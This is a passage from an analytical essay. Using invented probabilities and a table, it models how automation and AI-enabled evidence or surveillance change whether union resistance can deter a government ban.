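In the earlier example, automation cut the loss that unions could impose on a government from 30 to 15. Increasing the chance of effective resistance from 50% to 70% then raised the expected loss to 10.5, just enough to deter a ban worth 10 to the government.

Breaking that chance into steps shows where the increase might come from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that people learn of the ban in time and believe the evidence. If they do, there is an 80% chance that they agree the ban crossed a line, and if they agree, a 78% chance that enough of them act effectively. The overall chance is then about 50%. If AI raised each of the first two chances to 95%, the overall chance would be about 70%, even if people were no more willing to take risks than before.

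The table shows how much leverage unions could lose before the ban paid off.

| What AI achieves | Chance of effective resistance | Loss must exceed | Largest fall from a loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 50% | 20.0 | 33% |
| Better evidence and agreement | 70% | 14.3 | 52% |
| Perfect evidence and agreement | 78% | 12.8 | 57% |
| Certain resistance | 100% | 10.0 | 67% |

Even perfect evidence and agreement could not deter the ban once the loss fell below 12.8, because some people would still stay at home. When AI could do 80% of the strikers' work, the loss was only 6, too small to deter the ban even if resistance were certain.

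The government can also use AI to make people less willing to act. If surveillance cut the chance of this last step from 78% to 55%, the overall chance would fall back to about 50%, despite the better evidence and agreement. The expected loss the unions threaten would return to 7.5.

Evidence can also lead to losses that do not depend on the country's workers. If foreign governments responded to proof of the ban with sanctions that added a loss of 3, the government's total expected loss would be 10.5 even with a 50% chance of resistance at home. But foreign governments have their own interests, and the killings in El Fasher show that clear evidence may not lead them to act. They are more likely to act when unions, churches and voters in their own countries press them to, and automation could weaken some of those groups as well.
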